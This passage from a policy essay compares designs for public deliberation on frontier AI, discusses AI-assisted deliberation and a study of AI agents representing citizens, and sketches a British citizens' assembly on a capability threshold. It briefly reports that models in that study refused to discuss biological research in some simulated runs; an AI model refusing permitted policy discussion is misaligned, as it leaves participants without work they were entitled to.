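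An assembly's credibility as a witness is also doubtful. Choosing members by lottery can show that nobody handpicked them, but they would still depend on inspectors to detect a secret training run. A government that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to trust an assembly that repeated their findings. The US government might also doubt that members living in China could speak freely, and the Chinese government could raise doubts about members from America and its allies.

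### Comparing the designs

| | Two tracks | Divided tasks | Global assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yearly summits, with smaller meetings between them | Slow work done before an incident | Probably years for the full version |
| Dangerous information | Officials can share some of it | Specialists keep it | Members rely on summaries |
| Risk of biased briefings | Host sets the public track's agenda | Depends on who words the question about risk | Every major power would want to influence the material |
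| Authority | Governments are in the room | Needs a law or a firm promise | None of its own |
| Cost | Low, since the summits already exist | Moderate, but recurring | High |

The objection critics raise most readily is that public participation is too slow. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), 81% of the experts surveyed on European AI policy thought that AI would probably outpace regulators over the next decade. Kornbluh reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. An assembly that takes a year could easily be discussing models that no longer matter.

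A standing assembly would save the months that go into recruitment. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes permanent bodies that replace their members by lottery every six or twelve months. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries on subjects such as safety and economic change, which could reconvene quickly, with another jury to resolve conflicts between them. Both ideas would let discussion start sooner, but members would still need just as long to understand the subject. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, sees some slowness as a benefit because it leaves room to consider safety, though this is true only if AI companies wait for the result.

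Secrecy would be a problem for the two-track summit even within Track 1. The proposed Track 1 includes China, which Britain kept out of the testing session at Bletchley for security reasons. Track 1 members would probably also withhold their most sensitive results from each other. Dividing the tasks handles secrecy best, because citizens don't need to learn how to make a pandemic virus to decide that no company should release a model that helps people make one.

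The lack of authority is harder to fix, since a global assembly would depend on governments that had not asked for its advice. The experts in *Governing rapid technological change* considered new forms of public participation highly desirable but much less likely, and many warned against token participation. Before the Paris summit, DemocracyNext argued for local and regional deliberation over a single global assembly. That approach would suit local uses of AI better than frontier models.

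A global assembly on AI could build on one that already exists. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), by Reema Patel and Rich Wilson, describes the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly they help to run. The assembly began in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Its first subject was climate, and its organisers planned to turn to AI in early 2026. The named backers do not include the United States or China, whose cooperation a slowdown would need most. The United Nations could also receive an assembly's conclusions. IISD reports that Secretary-General António Guterres listed red lines among his four priorities at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026.

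Money is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Even a $10 million assembly would cost less than a thousandth of 1% of the $1.5 trillion valuation that Kornbluh gives for Anthropic. Who pays for the assembly matters more than how much it costs. Organisers could also save money by adding an AI question to an existing deliberation. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests that a standing climate assembly could take up AI's environmental effects. But if AI were discussed only in assemblies on other subjects, catastrophic risk would probably come up less often.

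### Using AI to hear more people

AI tools could make deliberation faster and cheaper by translating, explaining technical documents and summarising thousands of comments. In Taiwan, 447 people chosen by lottery discussed fraudulent deepfake advertisements in 44 online groups. An AI system showed them transcripts, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. The participants' proposals led to a law.

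Each table could put forward only ideas that everybody there could live with. Tang explains that tables therefore never put forward the most drastic proposals. This worked well for fraud, where people mostly wanted similar things, but it would be much less suitable for a proposal to pause AI development. If 30% of people could not live with a pause, a random table of ten would have a 2.8% chance (0.7 to the power 10) of including none of them. Unless discussion changed their minds, only about one table in 35 could put the proposal forward, even though 70% of people found it acceptable.

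Summaries can also lose unusual views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might fold these into a vague category or drop them. AI tools also tend to overstate how much people agreed, and readers can rarely check. Human organisers did much the same before the Paris summit, but AI could do it on a far larger scale. Weinberg would bar any tool that independent tests show is worse than human editors at preserving minority views.

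Landemore's plan begins with AI because it is fast. Companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and a draft could be ready within months. Live online deliberation would follow, and then citizens' assemblies that could change or replace the draft. The first step is technically possible, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. But the companies would be consulting the public on their own regulation. Landemore also cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that the values of 25 leading models are often more extreme than those of the average person in an 88-country survey.

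Other researchers have gone further and let AI agents take part in people's place. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). An agent interviews a person about AI policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In the main experiments, each group of agents divided a budget among four priorities, and the researchers measured how closely the result matched what each person wanted. For example, if someone wanted shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% but the group chose four equal shares, the score would be 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the budget would have to move to match that person's preference.

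The agents moved the result towards the preferences of the people they represented, but some did so more effectively than others. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if they spoke later, or if they were based on one company's model. Someone who had a better agent, or knew how to instruct one, would therefore have more influence over the result. When agents wrote a policy in words and had no budget to divide, they agreed at the earliest possible moment in all 1,000 discussions. A real group of citizens that agreed this quickly would probably have missed something.

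The researchers also asked 746 real people to compare three methods. Most preferred taking part themselves to having an agent represent them, and preferred an agent to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the other two methods and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. However, the people who took part themselves were talking to four AI agents, so the study did not compare agents with a human assembly. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of faithful representation, since people can't easily tell what their agent failed to argue.

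One possible advantage of agents for catastrophic risk is that they could discuss confidential test results that a company cannot show to the public. But the people they represented would not be able to check what the agents had done with those results. The models also refused to discuss biological research in 53 of the simulated runs, under 1% of the total. This is a drawback in a tool that might have to discuss engineered pandemics.

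Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels are more critical of simulated citizens and object to using them as a substitute for real participation. A sensible compromise would be to let agents look for arguments that an assembly has missed and leave the voting to people.

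### An assembly on one capability threshold

Britain could convene an assembly before the 2027 G20 summit, where it hopes to agree the Manchester Compact. The assembly would consider one capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers stricter rules. The design below illustrates how this might work.

The forum would ask its members, "What, if anything, should a company have to prove before it lets an AI system do most of the research that produces its successor?" The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were worried about this kind of automation. The wording lets members answer "nothing" or say that no proof would be enough. Members could also make up to five recommendations on other subjects, so they would not need to write an unofficial appendix to address an issue such as data centres.

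A lottery would select 120 people, which leaves a 0.2% chance that nobody in the group holds a concern shared by 5% of the public. To limit self-selection, the organisers would match the group to the population on age, sex, region, education and worry about losing control of AI. Another 500 people would answer the same surveys without attending, to help separate the effects of the discussion from those of the news.

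Two teams of experts would write the briefing, one that thinks such research is too dangerous to allow under current safeguards and one that thinks existing tests are good enough. Each team would choose its own speakers and reply to the other in print. Together they would write a page on what they disagree about and what evidence might settle it. Half the members would hear one team first and half the other, so that the surveys could show whether the order mattered.

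Some relevant test results would be secret. Members could send written questions to government testers, who would answer without revealing methods that could help an attacker. One expert with security clearance from each team would check the answers against the full results.

Members would vote on each condition separately. In an invented example, 96 of the 120 members would allow the research only if testers not paid by the company could stop it at any time, 14 would not allow it at all, and ten would require no proof. Kyi and colleagues write that policymakers often receive only recommendations with more than 75% support, which here would mean at least 91 votes. This assembly would instead publish every count, and any 12 members could add their own statement. Officials would then see a minority's fear of losing control even if it had not persuaded the other members.

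In Ireland, a parliamentary committee considers an assembly's recommendations. Governments that receive such advice may have to give reasons for rejecting it. The British government would accept a similar duty before anyone knew what the assembly had recommended.

| Weeks before the summit | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40 | The government publishes the question, the budget and its promise to reply |
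| 39–29 | Organisers recruit members, and the expert teams write and publish the briefing |
| 28, 26, 24 and 22 | Members meet for four weekends, about 56 hours in all |
| 20 | The assembly publishes its conditions and vote counts |
| 16 | AI companies operating in Britain and the government's testers reply in writing |
| 12 | The government accepts, changes or rejects each condition, with reasons |
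| 11 | A parliamentary committee questions ministers and assembly members |
| 10 | Britain circulates a draft text that includes the conditions it accepted |
| 0 | The summit takes place |

Fifty-six hours is more than members spent in Snohomish but only a little over half of what the Cambridge review board had. At an assumed £200 a day, paying the members would cost £192,000. Hotels, facilitators and the expert teams would cost several times more.

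A company might cross the threshold during those 40 weeks, so the government would ask companies at the start to give notice before doing so. Its testers would apply a temporary rule until the assembly finished. Members would remain available for a year to review how officials and companies handled any incident.

The companies might refuse to give notice, and the government might reject every condition. Any condition the government accepted would only be a proposal to the other G20 members. But British negotiators would have to put it forward, and the published draft would show whether they had.
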